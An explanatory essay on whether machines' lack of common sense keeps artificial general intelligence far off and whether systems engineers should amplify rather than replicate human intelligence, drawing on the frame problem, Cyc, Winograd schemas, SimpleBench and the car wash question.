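# Artificial general intelligence, common sense, and whether systems engineers should replicate or amplify human intelligence

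## What general intelligence, common sense and systems engineering mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, rather than only one, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Systems engineering is the specification, design, integration and testing of complex systems, including their human parts, over their whole life. Some systems engineers argue that machines lack common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely put into words, and that machines with human-level general intelligence are therefore a long way off. They conclude that engineers do better to use AI to strengthen human intelligence than to copy it. A person can accept the forecast about AGI without accepting this recommendation, or the reverse.

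### Systems engineering through one example

The *Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SEBoK), the profession's online reference work, describes systems engineering as an interdisciplinary approach to the full life cycle of products, services and enterprises, from the discovery of a problem through design and use to disposal.

Suppose a rural hospital wants blood samples from outlying clinics to reach its laboratory faster than they do by van. That is the user need, and it doesn't specify how the samples should travel. Engineers talk to the nurses, the laboratory staff, the aviation regulator and residents under the route. If a drone looks like the answer, they write requirements, which are statements precise enough to test: the aircraft shall carry 2 kg over 15 km in under 20 minutes, keep the samples cold, land within a metre of the pad in a strong crosswind, and fly home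 if it loses radio contact. During design, they divide these requirements among the parts (airframe, battery, cooled box, navigation software, landing pad, a human dispatcher) and specify how the parts connect. During integration, they put the parts together. Problems often appear at this stage. For example, the motors' magnetic field may disrupt a compass even though both passed their own tests.

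Verification checks whether the finished system meets its requirements. For example, someone loads the drone with 2 kg, flies it 15 km and times the flight. Validation checks whether the system serves its users' real needs. A drone can pass verification and still fail validation. It may meet every requirement while lab results come back no sooner, because the delay was in the lab's queue.

Both checks get harder when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data. SEBoK's article *Artificial Intelligence*, by Brown, McDermott and colleagues, notes that it is difficult to predict how a learned component will perform on data it has never met. Zoe Szajnfarber, Tom McDermott and Valerie Sitterle make a finer distinction, using a different drone example, in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a special issue of the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering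 (INCOSE). If a drone's controller learned to fly in simulation and its makers froze its parameters before delivery, acceptance testing might go much as it does for conventional equipment. The controller would still be fragile when its surroundings change, so its makers would have to think hard about where it will fly and how to monitor it there. A hospital drone trained over simulated summer fields, for example, may fly badly in snow.

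The dispatcher is on the list of parts because people are part of the system, so how much thinking to leave to her is a design decision. Amplification, also called augmented intelligence or intelligence augmentation, means building machines that make people more capable. For example, software forecasts the wind on each route and ranks the waiting flights, and the dispatcher decides. Replication means building machines that do by themselves what human intelligence does. Here the software would take the clinics' calls, weigh an urgent sample against the weather, and send the aircraft. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human approval. The dispatcher might approve every flight, only the unusual ones, or none.

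### What counts as general intelligence

Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) note at the start of *Pathways to AGI*, a critical study of the AI industry, that there is no agreed definition of AGI. The definitions they collect differ in what an examiner would have to measure.

One approach compares the machine with a human mind. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score AI against a well-educated adult. Any such comparison needs a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same test. Fletcher and Vu Khan object that most definitions don't specify the human, who could be the best person at each task, someone picked at random, an average, or all of humanity pooled. Naming an educated adult removes some of this vagueness, because it implies that the machine doesn't have to beat a grandmaster or compose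 a fugue, which few educated adults can do.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is stricter than DeepMind's wording because the system must outperform people and do so autonomously. It is also narrower, because much of what people do with their minds is unpaid. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes a hiring test. An agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI, and the threshold is reached when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Vu Khan discuss, Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Such a threshold measures commercial success at least as much as a machine's abilities, and Fletcher and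 Vu Khan suspect that it gives both companies reasons to postpone the declaration or keep the definition loose.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is how he defines intelligence. He argues that a developer can achieve high performance on any known task with enough data or narrow tuning. If two controllers land the hospital's drone equally well, one after a million simulated flights and the other after fifty, they have the same skill. But if both started with the same prior knowledge, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

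The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system that had gone through enormous training on every common office job might satisfy OpenAI's definition but do poorly by Chollet's if it needed another enormous round of training for each new job. A system that learned very quickly but had not yet been taught anything would do well by Chollet's definition and fail OpenAI's. A system could also answer whatever an educated adult can answer but do nothing until someone typed a question, so it would not be autonomous in OpenAI's sense.

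Some of the public disagreement about AGI comes from differing definitions. Fletcher and Vu Khan cite Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who suggests that current models may already be a kind of AGI because her company's model, Claude, writes code about as well as the company's best engineers. They also cite commentators who deny that AGI will ever come. They argue that matching humans in one field shows little more than specialised competence, since search engines surpassed human memory years ago and nobody considered them generally intelligent. They do grant that it is new for a single model to perform plausibly across a very wide range of settings. They expect superhuman results where the task is well specified and brittleness where goals conflict and information is missing. Such uneven ability, with some skills above the human level and others far below it, is called a jagged profile.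 A forecast that AGI is near or far is hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines AGI, because a jagged system may be close to meeting one definition and far from meeting another.

### Common sense

Common sense is the rarely stated, everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations, and the ability to apply it in unfamiliar cases.

If a customer asks for a cardboard box of jam jars to be left on the front step in the rain, any adult can use physical common sense to predict that the cardboard will soften and the bottom will give way when the customer lifts the box. The delivery instructions do not mention this because whoever wrote them took it for granted.

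At the next house a note reads "Please don't ring the bell, the baby is asleep." A human courier understands that the request is about noise, and so doesn't knock loudly or shout through the letterbox either. A drone that followed only the words would not ring the bell, but it might hover noisily outside the nursery window. It lacks the social knowledge of what the parents want and why they wrote the note.

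A system can have common-sense knowledge and fail to apply it. For example, it might correctly answer that rain weakens cardboard, but still leave a cardboard box on the step in the rain because nobody asked it about the rain.

For a systems engineer, this is also a specification problem. A requirement to land within a metre of the pad relies on the reader knowing not to land while a child is standing there. A human pilot applies that knowledge without noticing. Software has it only if an engineer wrote it down or training happened to instil it, and the test plan will also omit any case that nobody thought of.

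### Where systems engineers took up the question

Engineers used AI in their work long before a programme for it began in January 2019. That month, a workshop on the future of systems engineering at INCOSE's annual working meeting coined two labels. AI4SE, "AI for systems engineering", means AI that helps people do systems engineering. SE4AI, "systems engineering for AI", means systems engineering applied to systems that contain AI. In the drone project, using a language model to flag an untestable requirement is AI4SE, while running a test campaign for the learned landing controller is SE4AI.

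Systems engineers set out their agenda for AI in the March 2020 issue of INCOSE's magazine *INSIGHT*. Its centrepiece was the research roadmap that McDermott, DeLaurentis and colleagues (2020), in *AI4SE and SE4AI*, had drawn up for the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university research centre sponsored by the US Defense Department. SERC's announcement of the issue, *INCOSE INSIGHT* (2020), uses the phrase "augmented and artificial intelligence" and likens AI in engineering practice to a lever or a pulley, which gives a person mechanical advantage. Azad Madni and William Rouse each contributed an article on augmented intelligence, and the subtitle of Madni's book chapter *Augmented Intelligence* calls it a "human productivity and performance amplifier". The issue also covered the aim of replicating human intelligence. *As Smart as a Human?* (Brown, 2020) called for ways to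 assess how intelligent a system is, using models of human intelligence as a guide, partly so that engineers could compare designs. SERC's *AI4SE 2020 Report* (2020) lists both "augmented engineering" and the automation of human tasks and decisions among the themes of a workshop held that year.

SEBoK's article on AI comes closest to an official position. Brown and colleagues write that the original goal of AI was human-level intelligence in software and hardware, and that this goal is still "far from reachable in the near future". They name "augmented intelligence" as the goal of AI4SE, with gains such as larger-scale engineering models and more efficient searches of possible designs.

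SEBoK does not go as far as recommending that systems engineers amplify human intelligence instead of copying it. Its remark about human-level intelligence applies only to the near future and lacks a definition that would make it testable. Its remark about augmented intelligence covers the tools engineers use in their own work, not everything they build for others. The same article says that systems engineers have long sought to give their systems human-like thinking and autonomous decision-making, and it predicts that the next generation of systems will learn mainly from other machines.

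The forecast's age also matters. The AI article entered the reference work with version 2.4, according to SEBoK's *Acknowledgements and Release History*. It cites nothing later than 2021 and does not mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The forecast was still there in version 2.12, released in May 2025. SEBoK's *Version 2.13* (2025), the notes for the 17 November 2025 release, lists new and changed articles on the foundations and processes of systems engineering but none on AI. The AI article still carried the version 2.12 footer in January 2026, version 2.13 was still the current release in March 2026, and there is no sign of a later revision. The forecast is best read as a judgement from about 2021 that the editors have left in place, and it carries little weight as an assessment of today's systems.

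In the 2026 special issue, McDermott writes that AI4SE and SE4AI are no longer separable, because engineers use AI to build systems that contain AI and must then check both those systems and the tools used to build them. Megan Clifford, reviewing six years of workshops in the same issue, reaches the same conclusion.

### Two claims and four positions

That AGI is far off is a factual claim, while the view that engineers should amplify human intelligence rather than replicate it is normative, meaning it is about what people ought to do. The two claims are logically independent, and a reasonable person can accept both, only one, or neither.

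| | AGI is far off | AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| **Amplify** | Machines will depend on human judgement for a long time, so engineers should build tools for people. | Machines could soon do without human judgement, but people should keep the decisions, because people must answer for them. |
| **Replicate** | Human-level machines will take decades of research, and the result is worth the wait. | Human-level machines are within reach, and engineers should build them for the good they could do. |

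The systems engineers' argument belongs in the top left cell. Its recommendation follows from its forecast only if we add a premise, roughly that engineers should aim at what they can build soon. People in the bottom left cell reject that premise. Similarly, fusion researchers have worked for decades without producing a commercial reactor, and few of them see the delay as a reason to stop.

An argument for amplification can also avoid relying on slow progress in AI. In INCOSE's 2026 issue, Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle expect AI to change how engineers write requirements and build models "sooner than you think". Yet they also expect that systems engineering workflows "may never be fully automated", and that this will be intentional, because new systems express values that people have to supply. If they are right, this reason for amplification will still hold after AGI arrives. An engineer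 who favours amplification only because machines lack common sense would have to reconsider if machines acquired it.

A test score can therefore move someone from the left column to the right, but it cannot determine which row they choose. That choice depends partly on values and partly on other kinds of facts, such as whether people and AI systems show complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Szajnfarber and her co-authors warn that many systems designed around the separate strengths of humans and AI fail once engineers combine the two.

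The rows are also less distinct in practice. The software that ranks flights for the hospital's dispatcher could send them itself if someone removed the approval step. That change would move the system most of the way from amplification to replication, even though the model inside would be the same.

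## Why common sense was held to be the main obstacle

The argument that machines lack common sense, and so are a long way from general intelligence, is much older than AI4SE and SE4AI. Computer scientists and philosophers built it up over about sixty years. Put together from their work, it runs like this:

1. A machine with general intelligence needs common sense.
2. Common sense is vast, mostly unstated and open-ended.
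3. No known method gives a machine common sense.
4. Therefore AGI is far off.

People who wanted to build AGI agreed with the sceptics that it needs common sense. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap to AGI, begins with two famous machines that fell short of it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it would have needed substantial reprogramming to apply its skill to any other problem. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered. Adams and colleagues concluded that such systems lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old.

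This premise is a stronger claim under some definitions of AGI than others. If AGI has to match a well-educated adult, the premise is close to true by definition, since any such adult has common sense. If AGI only has to outperform people at most paid work, as in OpenAI's charter, the premise becomes the claim that most jobs regularly involve situations nobody prepared for. That is very plausible for a nurse's job but less so for a payroll clerk's.

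### McCarthy's programme and the frame problem

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made common sense a goal for programmers in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). By his definition, a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. For example, if told that it is raining and that Ann is outdoors without an umbrella, the program should deduce without being asked that Ann is getting wet. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) still quoted this definition.

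McCarthy did not specify how wide is wide enough, and there is still no clear standard. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) objects that recent calls for AI with common sense do not make clear what it would mean for a system to have it. This is a problem for sceptics too, because it is hard to judge how far off a goal is without a way to tell when a machine has reached it.

McCarthy's method was to write everyday knowledge as statements in logic and let the program deduce the rest. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes ran into what they called the frame problem. They were trying to prove that someone who looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it will end up talking to the friend. The proof failed because their premises did not guarantee that, after the caller looked up the number, the friend would still be at home or the caller would still have a telephone.

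The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case with two rules. After you paint an object a certain colour, it has that colour. After you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour. The programmer has to add rules, known as frame axioms, stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

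The number of statements needed to specify what each action leaves unchanged grows quickly. With 50 actions and 100 facts, there are 50 × 100 = 5,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, the programmer writes 100 statements about change and 4,900 about facts staying the same. Each new action can require as many as 100 more statements.

It would be far simpler to have a single default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because a new premise in classical logic never cancels an old conclusion, and the default must allow its conclusion to be cancelled if it turns out that someone moved the object into a pot of paint. Researchers spent much of the 1980s and early 1990s on logics in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have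 more or less solved the technical problem, so the 5,000 statements are no longer an obstacle.

Philosophers saw a wider problem behind the technical one, and the wider problem has lasted longer. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must then update its store of facts. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with anything like human knowledge can't recheck every fact each time it moves an arm, so it has to consider only the relevant ones. Which facts are relevant depends on the job. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is clear if it is cleaning the cupboard.

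The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here. A programmer can write rules about which facts matter in which context, but the robot then needs more rules to recognise the context, and those rules depend on a still broader context. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, added that anything might turn out to be relevant, and called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

This supports the premise that common sense is open-ended well, but with two limits. Much of the problem's importance comes from the assumption that a mind works by drawing inferences from stored sentences, although some philosophers argue that neural networks face the problem too. The problem also matters much less to an engineer who isn't aiming at human-level intelligence. The makers of the software that ranks flights for the hospital's dispatcher can decide in advance which facts the software should consider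 and leave the dispatcher to notice any others.

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing down common sense by hand for a program called Cyc. He would have preferred a program that learned by reading, but he thought a program needed common sense before it could read (Lenat 1995, *CYC*). For example, the word "pen" means different things in "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", and a reader who knows a few things about boxes and pens picks the right meaning at once. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. He planned to enter about a million statements, after which Cyc would know enough to start learning from text in the mid-1990s.

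No textbook or encyclopedia, even one for children, would print the statements. Examples include that nobody eats while asleep, and that other people's noses are normally visible but their hearts are not. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. These statements illustrate what "mostly unstated" means. Lenat observed that saying such things to another person would be confusing or insulting.

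Douglas Lenat's staff translated each statement for Cyc into a formal language based on predicate logic and assigned it to one or more contexts, because what is true in one situation may be false in another. For example, people can ordinarily see one another's noses but not their hearts, whereas in total darkness they can't see noses, and during an operation a surgeon can see a heart. The team built hundreds of specialised contexts for situations such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. A statement was treated as true by default within its context. Since nobody knew the exact probability that a nose is visible, the team mostly avoided numerical probabilities, and Cyc instead compared arguments for and against a conclusion.

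By 1995 the Cyc project had taken 100 person-years of work and held about a million hand-written statements covering roughly 100,000 concepts. One prototype caught errors in databases, such as an employee whose hiring date came before her birth. Commercial work followed, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a potential case of insider dealing that Cyc flagged. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc made the modest but real common-sense inference that they knew each other.

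In *Cyc*, an essay presented as the project's obituary, Liu puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that he would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The labour was close to his higher estimate. His team wrote over a hundred times his minimum number of rules, but Cyc still did not begin to learn by itself on the scale he had predicted.

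Outsiders could never examine Cyc properly because its owners kept most of it closed. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, note that the open version contained only a small fraction of the whole. The lack of public evidence that Cyc could educate itself by reading is therefore weaker evidence against it than a failed public test would be. Still, a company with such a machine would have had strong reason to show it.

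Lenat left it to experience to settle how far a user could get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked everyday knowledge. Chaudhri and more than thirty co-authors, many of them specialists in Cyc's kind of knowledge representation, consider the question still open. But they report great progress on many of the uses Lenat had in mind, including machine translation, grammar checking and speech understanding, and they credit much of it to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs. That progress counts against Lenat's belief that such tasks had to wait for a hand-built store of common sense.

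### Skill, perception and rare situations

Dreyfus had a more basic objection to projects like Cyc. He argued that much everyday competence is skill, which people can't write down because they never held it as a set of statements. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. The history of expert systems, 1980s programs that ran on rules supplied by specialists such as doctors, gave him some support. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributes their failure in new situations to subconscious knowledge that the specialists relied on but never put into the rules.

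Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent addition. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult it is. A machine may therefore do what people find hard and still be unable to do what they find easy, and a forecaster who extrapolates from chess to housework will be too optimistic.

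Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that situations follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few kinds are very frequent and a vast number of others are very rare. A research team can get promising results early by covering the frequent kinds, but each further gain takes more work than the last.

Suppose the hospital's drone can handle every common situation, and these account for 98% of its flights. In 10,000 flights it will still face 200 rare situations, such as a kite string across the route or a wedding party on the landing pad, and perhaps no two will be alike. Even if an engineer writes a rule for each one, next year's 200 will be different. A human pilot would handle most of them at first sight, and the sceptics say machines lack this ability.

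### The argument after deep learning

By the 2010s the leading systems relied on deep learning instead of hand-written rules. In deep learning, developers train a neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections, on large amounts of data. Mitchell argues that common sense remained an obstacle for these systems. Networks often learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. A network might learn to label a picture "cow" because of the green pasture behind the animal, then miss a cow on a beach.

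Mitchell traces overconfidence about AI to four fallacies. One is treating every success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another fallacy is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts.

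Another mistake is to trust the names given to programs and tests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked researchers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves that it understood anything. Mitchell extends the warning to tests, because a program can beat people on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its name by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. The last fallacy she describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. If thinking depends on having a body, a machine that has only read about the world may be missing something essential.

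These are good reasons to distrust a confident forecast that AGI is near, but they are weaker evidence that it is distant. The monkey comparison persuades us because we already know that nobody can climb to the moon, whereas in 2021 nobody knew whether deep learning had a similar limit. Mitchell herself wrote that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

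Marcus, a psychologist, thinks that large language models are missing something fundamental. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that developers have trained these models to produce plausible text, which need not be correct. In their view, the models match patterns and have no picture of the world that stays the same from one question to the next. For example, ChatGPT stated that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know.

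Lenat and Marcus's remedy is to combine language models with a system like Cyc, which can show each step of its reasoning. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, wrote that what Lenat attempted "still must be done". Lenat founded Cyc, so he was not a neutral judge of its rivals, but the errors he and Marcus found were real. The bigger problem is that they found only a handful of errors, all made by a 2023 chatbot. These errors show that the chatbot was unreliable, but not that learning from text is itself at fault, because a later model trained in much the same way might not make them.

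### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that nobody yet knows how to build AGI. To conclude that AGI is far off, we also have to assume that nobody will find out soon.

People usually support this extra step by citing failed predictions. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. But pessimists have a poor record too. By his own account, Lenat turned to hand-coding because he thought machine learning and language understanding would probably never scale up. Both have since scaled up in large language models, without a hand-built store of common sense.

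The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that no known method gives a machine common sense. Cyc is weak evidence for this premise. Its failure counts against writing knowledge down by hand, which requires somebody to notice each piece of knowledge and put it into words. Learning from data doesn't require this, so it could succeed where Cyc failed. The diagnosis that Singh and colleagues gave in 2004 is weak evidence for a similar reason. They blamed AI's slow progress on methods that programmers had tailored to one domain at a time, but a model that learns from text on almost every subject isn't tailored in that way.

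Those who expect learning to succeed reply that text, images and practice carry much unstated knowledge. Hardly anyone writes that you have to be awake to eat, but in many stories people wake up and then have breakfast. A program that learns to predict the next word will predict better if it picks up this pattern. Photographs show cups standing on tables and almost never hanging in the air. A robot that practises lifting things can learn about weight and friction, which is closer to the knowledge Moravec had in mind. Dreyfus's objection also loses some force, because he was attacking the idea that know-how consists of stored statements, and neural networks don't store it that way.

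Chaudhri and colleagues grant much of this reply. Although they want a new public store of checked knowledge, they accept that language models contain enormous amounts of implicit knowledge and perform very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world. Winograd schemas, the sort of puzzle Lenat thought statistics could never solve, have become a standard test for these models.

Sceptics reply that a system can have a fact and still fail to apply it when it matters. ChatGPT had the fact that Romeo killed himself but did not use it one question later. Chaudhri and colleagues write that it has been difficult to formally guarantee how and when a language model will use its implicit knowledge, and that teams working on robot planning still build the everyday knowledge they need from scratch for each project. They also cite a survey of the AI community in which 61.8% of respondents thought,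 perhaps wrongly, that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit statements and rules.

The lack of guarantees is a serious problem for anyone who has to certify a drone, however often the model gets things right. But the rejoinder is weaker support for the claim that no known method works, because people also fail to apply what they know. Novice chess players, for example, overlook consequences that they had all the information to work out. Everyone has lapses of this kind, so they don't prove a lack of common sense. A better test is how often a machine fails to use what it has learned in unfamiliar situations, compared with people in the same situations, and whether better training reduces those failures. If it does, learning from data is a method that works, even if no model is ever perfect. If the failures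 persist in rare situations however much data the developers add, Marcus is right that something is missing.

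## What tests of common sense have shown

Since about 2010, researchers have written tests that compare how machines and people handle everyday situations. On one of these, SimpleBench, the best models' scores rose from half the human score to roughly equal to it in about two years. But models still fail some questions that most adults get right, and researchers disagree about what either result proves.

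### The trophy and the suitcase

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed replacing the Turing test with short reading questions that each have one obvious answer. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge who chats with it by typing takes it for a person. The researchers disliked this test because it rewards deception. The machine has to invent details such as its height and parents, and chatbots in competitions had got by on jokes and evasions.

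A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say which object is too big, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random.

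The pairing prevents programs from scoring well with simple tricks. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase in both versions, so it will get one right and one wrong. Over many pairs it will average 50%, the same as guessing. Any trick that relies on word order or grammar fails in the same way. To do better, a program has to react correctly to the one word that changed, and Levesque and colleagues thought this required knowing how objects fit inside other objects.

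"The Winograd Schema Challenge" calls its test "Google-proof", meaning that word statistics from a huge body of English text should be of little use. In one schema, Joan thanks Susan for all the help she had "given" or "received". "She" is Susan with "given" and Joan with "received", although the two words occur in very similar contexts. The paper also excludes schemas in which word associations give away the answer. For example, it rejects one in which a racecar zooms past a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, and replaces the racecar with a delivery truck.

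### How the schemas fell

The Winograd Schema Challenge at first seemed as hard as its designers had hoped. In a 2016 contest, the best of six programs answered 58% of 60 pronoun questions correctly. Large language models later did much better. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records scores on a standard set of 273 schema sentences of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. People score about 95%. The winning models had learned from large amounts of text, and their developers had then trained them further on similar pronoun problems.

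Two of the challenge's three designers, Davis and Morgenstern, helped write this account of its defeat, as did Gary Marcus. They concluded that the winning systems had not shown common sense. They think their main mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do so too.

Researchers have given several reasons for distrusting models' scores on the Winograd schemas. One group found that 37 of the 273 sentences contained word associations that give the answer away. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. When another team scored the models more strictly and corrected for remaining clues and for knowledge picked up from the training text, the scores dropped significantly. The schemas also cover a narrow range of topics. Only one deals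 with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming.

The giveaway sentences alone cannot explain the result. A system that scores 90.1% gets 246 of the 273 sentences right. Even if those include all 37 giveaways, it also got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. Leakage and specialised training are more serious worries, because they could affect every sentence.

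In 2011, long before any machine did well on this kind of puzzle, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever ways to solve it without solving the problem of understanding. It would therefore be unfair to accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts after they lost. Hofstadter's warning has held up better than the prediction that statistics learned from text would not be enough. Douglas Lenat made much the same prediction to justify Cyc, and it was wrong for pronouns at least.

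WinoGrande was an attempt to repair the test. Its makers paid online workers to write roughly 44,000 similar problems and used software to filter out those with statistical clues to the answer. Kocijan and colleagues report that many of the problems are flawed and that language models scored close to humans here too. They now doubt that any large collection of small, similar questions can measure common sense. They would prefer longer tasks, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions about it, although these are much harder to mark.

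### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench also uses multiple-choice questions, which cover space and time, social behaviour, and wording designed to mislead. According to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the test has 213 questions with six options each. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The standard instructions tell the model to reason step by step and pick the most realistic answer.

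On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, the human baseline is 83.7%. When the benchmark was new, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% in late 2025. In June 2026, Mikhail Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 81.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%.

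| | Score | When |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17% | |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | Late 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | June 2026 |
| Nine people | 83.7% | |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% (unconfirmed) | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% (unconfirmed) | September 2026 |

The September scores come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a company that makes a web browser with AI features. Tabbit's editors took them from the leaderboard on 8 September but label them unverified because they could not recheck the original. The introduction on SimpleBench's own site still lists Claude Fable as the top model, with people ahead of every model tested.

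The human baseline is rough, so whether a model has passed it matters less than it may seem. Tabbit reports that each of the nine people answered 25 random questions, which makes 225 answers, or about one person per question. If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true human average could easily be 79% or 88%. The margin would be wider if the nine differed much in ability. They were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they don't represent adults in general. Claude Fable 5's 81.9% and Claude Fable 5.1's 86.6% both fall inside the margin.

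Model scores rose 40 points from o1-preview to Claude Fable 5, in under two years, which is much too large a rise for the same explanation. Part of the gain may come from contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or similar ones. This is possible because the SimpleBench team offers a public question set and an online test. Developers may also have trained their models on trick questions in general. Still, anyone who argues that no known method gives a machine common sense has to explain why the failures this test was built to expose have become much rarer.

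At the low end of the late-2025 SimpleBench leaderboard, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 10.7%, clearly worse than guessing. A model can only do that if something steers it away from the right answers. SimpleBench therefore measures the ability to avoid tempting wrong answers as well as everyday knowledge, and a person who reads carelessly will also lose points.

### The car wash question

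One question became famous in early 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many chatbots recommended walking, but the person has to drive because the car must be at the car wash.

Felix Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test run in February 2026 by Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Opper asked each of the 53 models ten times to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasons. Five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. Opper also had a survey firm ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that 48 of the models did worse than this, but his table shows 46. Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since the article recommends a kind of product that the company sells, but it has published the data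 from every run.

Wunderlich had expected far more people to answer correctly. The other 28.5% presumably know that a car wash needs a car, and were probably clicking quickly. If haste can explain their answers, a machine's wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge either.

Oddly, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right all ten times, while the much stronger GPT-5.2 was never right. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on a first trial, but only because it reasoned that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than a short drive. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose "walk".

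*The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports an experiment on what goes wrong, in which researchers compared the probabilities that seven models gave to the words "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. The average odds for walking ranged from about 9 to 1 in one model to about a million to 1 in another.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and ran the same series for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Distance should not matter for the car wash, but it affected every model's answer. Mentioning a car wash instead of a coffee shop shifted the odds towards driving by a roughly constant amount at all distances. The models evidently distinguished the two errands, but they weighed the need for the car against the short distance, when that need should have settled the question.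 Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this error salience bias, because a number stated in the question outweighs an unstated requirement.

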